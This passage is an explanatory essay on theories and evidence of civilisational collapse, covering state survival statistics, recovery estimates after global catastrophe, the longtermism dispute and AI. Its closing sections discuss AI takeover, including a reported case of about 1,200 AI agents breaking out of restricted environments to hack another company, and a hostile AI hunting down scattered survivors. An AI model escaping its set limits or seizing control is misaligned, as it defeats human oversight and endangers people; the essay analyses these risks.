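Here r sets how fast the empire expands at first, α is the yearly growth rate of its administrative burden, and t is time measured from the empire's peak. The empire grows until the peak, then shrinks because the burden outweighs the gains. For Britain, the best-fitting α was about 7 per cent a year. The actual Colonial Service grew from roughly 1,000 overseas officers around 1900 to nearly 18,000 posts in 1954, an estimated 5 to 7 per cent a year.

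The match is interesting, but the burden in this model grows with time whatever the empire does, so decline is certain from the start. The curve also fits Nazi Germany, which lost its conquests to the Allied armies, so a good fit is weak evidence about causes. Roman and colleagues also removed some sudden losses from the data as probable quirks of record-keeping, including a drop in Mongol territory from 24 to 11 million square kilometres in a single year. Leaving out a loss that large is strange in a study of collapse. Their second check, on Qing China, shows why the two theories are hard to separate. State spending rose by about 2 per cent a year, close to the model's estimate, but mainly because the government was fighting rebellions, which Tainter could count as a cost of complexity and Kemp as a cost of extraction.

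### Do states become more fragile with age?

Kemp's most systematic evidence is the 2023 survival analysis he published with Scheffer and others. They studied 324 states from Kemp's MOROS database and checked the results against 291 political units in Seshat.

Summaries differ on the period covered. *Why civilizations collapse* (2024) gives it as 2000 BCE to 1800 CE. Kemp and his co-authors give the same dates in the BBC's *Why societies grow more fragile and vulnerable to collapse as time passes* (2025), but call this 3,000 years when it is 3,800. Washington State University's figure of five millennia better fits the full database, which Kemp describes in *The Mortality of States (MOROS) Dataset* (2024) as more than 440 states from 3100 BCE to 2021.

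The method starts with the survival pattern we would see if a state's age did not affect its risk of ending. Suppose every state has a 0.5 per cent chance of ending each year. The share that survives for t years is 0.995^t, which is about 37 per cent after 200 years. A 200-year-old state is then as likely as a new one to survive the next century. Suppose instead that the yearly risk starts at 0.1 per cent, climbs steadily to 0.9 per cent over two centuries and stays there. The numbers are invented, but Scheffer and colleagues found a risk curve of this shape.

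| Years since founding | Share surviving, constant risk of 0.5% | Share surviving, risk rising from 0.1% to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 61% | 74% |
| 200 | 37% | 37% |
| 300 | 22% | 15% |

The group of states with constant risk and the group whose risk rises with age are the same size after 200 years, so researchers need the full distribution of lifespans to detect ageing. If risk is constant, a state of any age has a 61 per cent chance of lasting another century. If risk rises with age, that chance falls from 74 per cent for a new state to 41 per cent for a 200-year-old one.

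Scheffer and colleagues found the same rise and plateau in both databases, whereas in human ageing the risk of death keeps doubling every six or seven years. The result held when they left out dynasties, which tend to be short-lived. They used both early and late estimates for disputed dates.

An earlier study by Arbesman found no ageing in 42 empires between 3000 BCE and 600 CE. By Kemp's summary, an empire was as likely to end at age 20 as at age 200. The sample may have been too small to show the effect. About 25 of the 42 empires would reach age 100 under one of the patterns in the table and about 31 under the other, and chance could easily shift either number by three. *Contact Inequality* (2020), a paper about the likely age of alien civilisations, also found that a constant-risk curve with an average of 336 years fits past human civilisations well, though its sample was not representative.

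The larger study is better evidence, but part of the ageing effect could come from how Kemp chose the states. To qualify for MOROS, a state needed institutions that could work without its ruler's charisma. This requirement would tend to exclude a conqueror's realm that fell apart when he died, which makes young states look safer than they were. It could explain a low risk in the first few decades, but it less easily explains a rise that continues for two centuries. The Seshat check isn't fully independent, because Kemp compiled MOROS partly from Seshat.

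A bigger problem with using the result as evidence about collapse is that the data count state terminations, many of which were not collapses. Even a change as mild as Rome's move from republic to empire counts. Kemp also left out the Maya, the Indus Valley civilisation and Rapa Nui, which are among the collapses archaeologists argue about most, because their dates or their status as states were too uncertain. He says the database would be far more useful if it separated collapses from other terminations.

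The study also did not test whether inequality caused the rising risk. Scheffer and colleagues name growing inequality and extractive institutions as potential mechanisms, but also environmental degradation and increasing complexity, so the result fits Diamond's and Tainter's theories as well as Kemp's. *Retrodicting the rise, spread, and fall of large-scale states* simulates states with lifetimes of around 200 years, but by another mechanism. Their populations grow until there are too few elite positions, and the state then breaks down. Only 30 per cent of the simulated states ended this way, and growing neighbours annexed the rest.

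Some separate evidence suggests that societies weaken before they collapse. In the BBC article, Kemp and his co-authors point to the first farmers of Europe and the Pueblo societies of the American Southwest, whose populations recovered more slowly from droughts and other shocks shortly before a collapse. The Pueblo crises came around 700, 890, 1145 and 1285. Slow recovery is a sign of lost resilience, but inequality, worn-out soil or institutions that used too many resources could each have caused that loss.

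### Were ordinary people better off?

Kemp believes many collapses were good for most of the people who lived through them. His main modern example is Somalia, whose dictatorship fell in 1991. A decade later, deaths in childbirth were down by 30 per cent, infant mortality by 24 per cent and extreme poverty by almost 20 per cent. Somalia also improved on most measures compared with Kenya, Djibouti and Ethiopia, so a general trend in the region can't explain all the gains. But school enrolment and adult literacy fell.

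The comparison with the neighbours makes this serious evidence. But comparing the start and end of a decade leaves out the people who died in the civil war and famine in between. Somalis could also trade with a world that had not collapsed and receive money from relatives abroad, while Bronze Age farmers could not. Kemp himself had earlier called collapse "a double-edged sword". CSER's *Civilisational collapse has a bright past* (2019) quotes an essay in which he notes that Iraq suffered 100,000 deaths in the first year and a half after the 2003 invasion, and that the slave trade returned to Libya after its government fell in 2011.

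For the ancient world, Kemp relies partly on the richer commoners' tombs that followed Egypt's Old Kingdom and partly on the *Admonitions of Ipuwer*, an Egyptian lament about the disorder. Its writer complains more about insolent servants and impoverished nobles than about hunger, and he objects that Egypt's corn had become common property. Kemp's use of this hostile source is clever, because the writer had no reason to make the poor look fortunate, although he did have reason to exaggerate how far the social order had been overturned.

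Kemp also uses evidence about health, but much of it concerns farming in general. He says ice-age foragers were taller and healthier than the farmers who replaced them, and he cites deformed knees and toes in the skeletons of early farming women, who spent hours grinding grain. This evidence suggests that the move to farming was hard on people, but it doesn't show that the end of a state helped them, because most survivors of a collapse went on farming.

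Skeletons from before and after the end of a state are more relevant, but the evidence from them is mixed. In the Thessaloniki study, the remaining life expectancy of a twenty-year-old fell from 24.4 years in the Hellenistic period to 21.9 under Rome, which fits Kemp's view of empires. But it fell much more after Byzantine rule ended. That was one city passing from one empire to another, not a societal collapse, so the decline is only a reason not to assume that people gained whenever a state fell.

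Lower taxes are the most plausible benefit, since a farmer could keep more of the harvest once the tax collector stopped coming. But Kemp's case is much stronger if most of the missing population of Mycenaean Greece moved to villages that archaeologists can't detect than if most of them died, because better conditions for the survivors would hardly make such a deadly collapse good overall.

Penguin Random House, the book's American publisher, makes the more cautious claim that collapse often turned out better for the general population than for the richest 1 per cent. That could be true even if everyone lost, as long as the rich lost more. The evidence supports this version better than the claim that ordinary people usually gained.

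In an interview with the German newspaper taz, Kemp says that we should prevent any kind of societal collapse (Obermeier, 2026, *Historiker Luke Kemp über Zivilisationen*). According to his 2019 essay, the results of past collapses varied so much partly because people did better when they could return safely to another way of life. A peasant with his own field could do that far more easily than someone in the city of Rome who lived on grain shipped from Egypt.

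## What existential-risk researchers infer about recovery, extinction and AI

### Choosing a theory

Existential-risk researchers need a theory of collapse that also applies to the present. Sabin Roman's chapter *Theories and Models* (2023) compares the main candidates. It appears in *The Era of Global Risk*, a textbook that CSER co-founder Martin Rees co-edited.

Roman rejects single-cause explanations of collapse. Societies face shortages, invasions and class conflict from the start, and they usually survive. He therefore considers it cherry-picking to blame a collapse on the last drought or revolt before it without explaining why the society could no longer cope. The same objection applies to Kemp's argument from inequality.

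Roman prefers theories built on feedback, in which the result of a change acts back on its cause. Such theories explain how a society becomes fragile before any shock arrives. In Thomas Malthus's theory, a growing population eats more food, and the resulting shortage shrinks the population. The economist Ester Boserup added a second loop, in which population growth pushes farmers to invent better methods. These raise output, but each hour of work yields less than before. Roman treats Tainter's theory as Boserup's point extended to all problem-solving.

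A society's fragility may matter less for some modern threats. Rome had fought Germanic tribes for centuries, so its final defeats need an explanation beyond the attacks themselves. No society has ever been through a large nuclear war, and such a war could destroy even a robust society.

Roman is also cautious about prediction, because models that simulate many individuals or communities have so many adjustable settings that building one can become "a very sophisticated curve-fitting exercise". The World3 model, used in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), has 16 changing quantities and 80 fixed parameters. Its standard run matches later data well, but those data cover decades of growth, so they do little to test its forecast that industry will peak this century and then decline.

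The astrophysicist J. Richard Gott uses a much simpler method to estimate how long humanity will last. He assumes that we are not living at a special moment, so there is a 95 per cent chance that today falls in the middle 95 per cent of humanity's lifespan. If it does, humanity's future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as its past. For a species 200,000 years old, that is between 5,100 years and 7.8 million years. Roman finds such a range too wide to be informative.

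### Would anyone survive?

Luisa Rodriguez, who has worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked whether a global collapse would kill everyone within about a generation. She defined collapse as almost all the world's industrial food, water, power, transport and communication systems, along with effective government, failing at the same time for more than six months. She estimated what would follow a collapse, but not how likely one is.

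| Initial deaths | Survivors | Other damage | Her judgement of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | No major damage to infrastructure or climate | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Major infrastructure damage, severe climate change | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | Extensive infrastructure damage, temporary climate change | Fairly unlikely |

Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes more likely than not only when the initial catastrophe leaves somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people alive. A less deadly catastrophe could still lead to a collapse that kills nearly all the initial survivors. In her first scenario, four billion people survive the initial catastrophe. She doubts that every critical system would then fail, but if they did, she expects only tens of millions of people to be left once stored supplies ran out.

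Rodriguez's optimism that humanity would avoid extinction rests largely on the number of separate groups of survivors. If each of n groups has the same independent chance p of dying out, the chance that all of them do is pⁿ. Suppose 8 million survivors live in 800 groups of 10,000, and each group has a 99 per cent chance of dying out. The chance of extinction is then 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 it would be 45 per cent, but she thinks a 99 per cent chance of dying out is implausible for groups that large.

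The result depends heavily on the groups' fates being independent, as Rodriguez acknowledges. Adding a 1 per cent chance of one event that kills every group, such as a disease that reaches them all, raises the risk in the first example about thirtyfold. Isolation protects the groups from shared disasters, but it can also cause them to lose skills. In the interview *Luisa Rodriguez on why global catastrophes seem unlikely to kill us all* (Wiblin and Harris, 2021), she mentions Polynesian islanders who lost the ability to build boats. Small groups have fewer teachers and learners, so the separation that helps humanity survive could also slow its recovery.

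### Would industry return?

In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher William MacAskill argues that humanity would probably recover even if 99 per cent of people died. According to A Happier World, a video series that summarises his chapter, this would leave 80 million people, about as many as lived in 2500 BCE. Unlike people then, the survivors would have machines to copy and books to learn from. MacAskill worries about coal, because survivors might be unable to make renewable energy equipment at first and we are rapidly using up the coal that is easy to reach. Leaving some of it in the ground could therefore help survivors rebuild, as well as limit climate change.

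In a second article, Rodriguez estimated the odds that a world reduced to hunting and gathering would recover. She drafted it in 2019–2020 and published it more than two years later, warning that parts were probably wrong. She expects that people would invent farming again, because it began independently in several regions after the last ice age. Industrialisation began only once, in Britain. This may mean that the right conditions are rare, or only that the idea spread before anyone else could develop it separately.

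Rodriguez's best guess is that those conditions arise about once in 10,000 years. If the chance is the same every year, the wait has a 90 per cent probability of lasting between about 500 and 30,000 years. If Britain was very lucky, the average wait could be 90,000 years. She expects surviving tools and knowledge to shorten these times considerably, and estimates 100 to 3,700 years in the best case and 1,000 to 33,000 years in a pessimistic one.

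She then asks whether humanity would last that long. She uses the survival of the genus *Homo* to estimate a 1 in 870,000 chance of natural extinction each year. At that rate, humanity has a 99.99 per cent chance of surviving 100 years and about a 96 per cent chance of surviving 33,000. She puts the chance of recovery at 97 to 99.99 per cent.

These are only the odds that humanity survives long enough to recover. The calculation assumes that industry returns if people have enough time, and it leaves out any disasters they cause in the meantime. If a lack of coal made industrialisation impossible, a few thousand extra years would not help. By the time Rodriguez published the draft, she thought permanent stagnation was somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming harder for hundreds of thousands of years.

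Haydn Belfield agrees that extinction after a collapse and unrecoverable collapse are both unlikely, though he doesn't rule out either. In a comment on A Happier World's summary, he says it matters more which ethical and political systems would dominate the recovered world, since they could be much worse than today's. History is more useful on that question, because many societies did rebuild, with varied results. Wismayer reports Kemp's view that hierarchies always returned stronger. He also says that the fall of Mycenaean Greece prepared the way for Athenian democracy, but about seven centuries separate the two, so it's hard to give the collapse much credit.

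### Are local collapses evidence about a global one?

Kemp expects a global collapse to be far worse than any before it. Elites fight to regain control when a state breaks down. He points out in the Burlington Gazette's *History is best told as a story of organized crime* that they once used swords and muskets but now have nuclear weapons. Most people have also lost the skills to feed themselves. Because every country belongs to one economic system, a failure could spread to all of them. Penguin, his British publisher, summarises the likely result as "global, swift and irreversible".

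Kemp's point about skills is true of London but much less true of rural Malawi. Rodriguez estimates that there are 1 to 2 billion subsistence farmers, and assumes that at least a tenth of them would keep the land and supplies they need. That would leave more than 50 million capable farmers even after half the world had died. Kemp's argument is a good reason to expect billions of deaths, but not extinction.

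His argument that past recoveries relied on neighbours is stronger. Supporters of the optimistic view often cite Hiroshima, where about 140,000 people died and the population returned to its former level within a decade. Rodriguez recalls that one bank there reopened within days, although she believes the bomb had killed all its staff. If so, people from elsewhere must have reopened it. Mycenaean Greece also needed outsiders to recover. The Greeks lost writing after about 1200 BCE and regained it centuries later by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, a people across the sea. After a global collapse, survivors would have old books and machines, but no working society to copy or trade with.

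Past collapses are decent evidence that people can live without a state, but they don't help much in estimating how fast a whole world would rebuild. The Black Death is a better guide to the effects of mass death. It killed about a tenth of humanity, and Europe's population took two centuries to recover, but most governments and farms survived. No collapse has ever killed more than a fifth of the world's people, according to A Happier World, so any estimate for losses of 90 per cent is an extrapolation.

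Tainter gives a reason why today's states might collapse together. Complex societies now cover the planet and compete with one another, so a country that slowed its growth to avoid a later collapse would risk domination by a rival. They all therefore have to keep devoting resources to complexity. This is only a tendency, since Somalia's state collapsed in 1991 while neighbouring states survived.

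The claim that a global collapse would be irreversible has the least support. To prevent recovery, something would have to keep harming the survivors or remove a resource they could not replace. Rodriguez's analysis of extinction does not settle whether a collapse would be irreversible, because she deliberately left out the possibility of a second catastrophe.

### How likely is a global collapse?

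The New York Times headline for Ed Simon's 2025 review of Kemp's book mentions a "1-in-3 chance" of apocalypse. It gives no date or method, and "apocalypse" could mean a global collapse, the deaths of billions or extinction. Kemp has called "self-termination" the most likely outcome for today's global society. The two statements are compatible if they concern different events or periods, or if "most likely" only means more likely than any single alternative. Without knowing which explanation applies, we can't treat one in three as a forecast of collapse.

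Other well-known estimates have been confused in similar ways. The show notes for *Existential Risks*, an interview with Kemp on the podcast The Great Simplification, list Diamond's estimate of a 49 per cent chance of collapse by 2050. They give the philosopher Toby Ord's 1 in 6 as a chance of collapse, but Ord was estimating the chance of existential catastrophe. They describe Martin Rees's 50 per cent as a risk of extinction, but he was asking whether present civilisation would survive the century.

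In the forecasting tournament described in *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. Superforecasters, who have unusually good records of prediction, gave 9 and 1 per cent. Dividing the experts' medians suggests, crudely, that they expected about three in ten catastrophes to end in extinction. Rodriguez is much more optimistic. AI may account for part of the difference, because the tournament included it, while her scenarios are pandemics, nuclear war and asteroid impacts. AI was also the risk on which experts and superforecasters disagreed most.

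### The dispute over longtermism

How much a recoverable collapse matters depends partly on ethics. Cremer and Kemp (2024) argue in *Democratising Risk* that a "techno-utopian approach" dominates existential-risk research. It combines three views. Total utilitarians want the greatest total wellbeing, however many people share it. Transhumanists see value in becoming or creating technologically enhanced beings. Strong longtermists think that effects on the far future should often decide what we do now.

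Together, these views imply that the future is enormously valuable. Cremer and Kemp cite one estimate that it could contain 10⁵⁸ happy simulated lives. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who gave the field its standard definitions, counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe. By his definition, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war.

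The approach also makes collapse look less important. If a collapse killed seven billion people but humanity had a 97 per cent chance of full recovery, it would be 3 per cent as bad as certain extinction, counting only the long-term future. Someone who cared mainly about people alive today would see little difference between the two.

Cremer and Kemp object that few people share these values. In a survey they cite, only 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified as consequentialists, and total utilitarians are a small part of that group. Cremer and Kemp want researchers to study the causes of extinction separately from the question of how bad it would be, and to give the public more say in which risks are worth taking.

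Cremer and Kemp concede that the number of people who share a moral view doesn't settle whether it is right. A longtermist can also reply that worrying about extinction doesn't require enthusiasm for simulated people. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that losing all future generations would be a far greater tragedy than the deaths of 99 per cent of people alive. Cremer and Kemp accept that other moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, such as duties to later generations, but deny that these reasons show that the far future outweighs the present.

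Their own proposal can't entirely remove values from the research. Kemp's threshold for a global catastrophe, the loss of a quarter of humanity, is also a judgement about which losses matter most. But researchers can report expected deaths and the chance of recovery as separate numbers, so readers who reject longtermism can still use the results.

### AI and concentrated power

Kemp sees AI mainly as a new way for some people to dominate others. Wismayer reports that Kemp identifies modern forms of all three kinds of "Goliath fuel": data is a lootable resource, autonomous drones are monopolisable weapons, and mass surveillance helps to cage people in. Kemp calls one possible future the "Silicon Goliath", in which advanced algorithmic systems crush democracy and freedom.

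Early arms races are a good parallel for competition in AI. When one city-state armed itself, its neighbours felt they had to do the same, and governments and companies now have similar reasons not to let a rival get ahead. Data is a weaker match for grain, because copying people's data doesn't leave them without food, as taking their grain did. Advanced computer chips are a closer match for bronze, since a small group can control the supply.

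In the epilogue to *Goliath's Curse*, extracts of which appear in *A History of Societal Collapse* (2025), Kemp lists laboratories trying to build human-level AI among his "Agents of Doom", alongside fossil-fuel companies and arms manufacturers. He asks readers not to work for or invest in them. He also wants to break up technology monopolies and have randomly chosen citizens oversee corporations. He finds it strange that the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed a 2023 statement warning of extinction from AI while their companies were building it.

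AI could also undermine Kemp's prediction of collapse. In his theory, extraction weakens a state partly because its subjects stop supporting it, as when Cahokia's people left and Balkan miners joined the Visigoths. A government that used AI in place of soldiers, officials and taxpayers would depend much less on its subjects' cooperation. The Silicon Goliath might then be harsher than earlier states and also last longer. We can't infer from past collapses whether it would, because every earlier ruler needed people to grow food and fight.

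### Has AI escaped diminishing returns?

Roman extends Tainter's argument to modern research. By one measure he cites, the efficiency of drug companies' research fell 100-fold between 1950 and 2010, halving about every nine years. He also cites a 2021 article on the rising financial cost and environmental impact of deep learning, the method behind today's AI.

Rising costs alone don't show falling returns, because the benefits may be growing faster. By 2026 AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the 2021 figures are a poor guide to current returns. But counting theorems, like counting patents, doesn't measure their value.

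Drug research offers a better test. If AI steadily lowers the full cost of each useful new drug, including the cost of chips and electricity, it will have reversed one of the clearest cases of diminishing returns. AI would then allow society to sustain more complexity, as fossil fuels do in Tainter's theory. Tainter would expect new problems to use up the gain eventually, and AI itself creates some of them, such as the need to defend computer networks against AI.

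### Takeover by AI systems

Past societies offer no real parallel for AI systems that take control from humans. The closest may be an empire that loses power to its own hired soldiers. The eighteenth-century historian Edward Gibbon partly blamed Rome's fall on its growing reliance on mercenaries from beyond the frontier. But the Germanic kings who replaced Roman rule still needed farmers and taxpayers, so they had reason to keep most people alive. AI systems that could run their own power stations and factories would not need people.

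Evidence about this risk has to come mainly from AI itself. In *The Perfect Apocalypse*, Bryant (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents that were supposed to stay inside restricted environments hacked into another company that July. He also says that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, puts the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. The incident shows that AI agents can get past the limits people set for them, but not that they could defeat humanity. Hubinger's figure is an expert's judgement, and the history of Rome or the Maya gives us little reason to raise or lower it.

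Rodriguez's reassuring calculation doesn't apply to an AI takeover either. It depends on scattered groups facing separate dangers, such as a drought that hits one valley but not the next. A hostile AI system could hunt down each group in turn, so having 800 groups instead of eight might add little protection.
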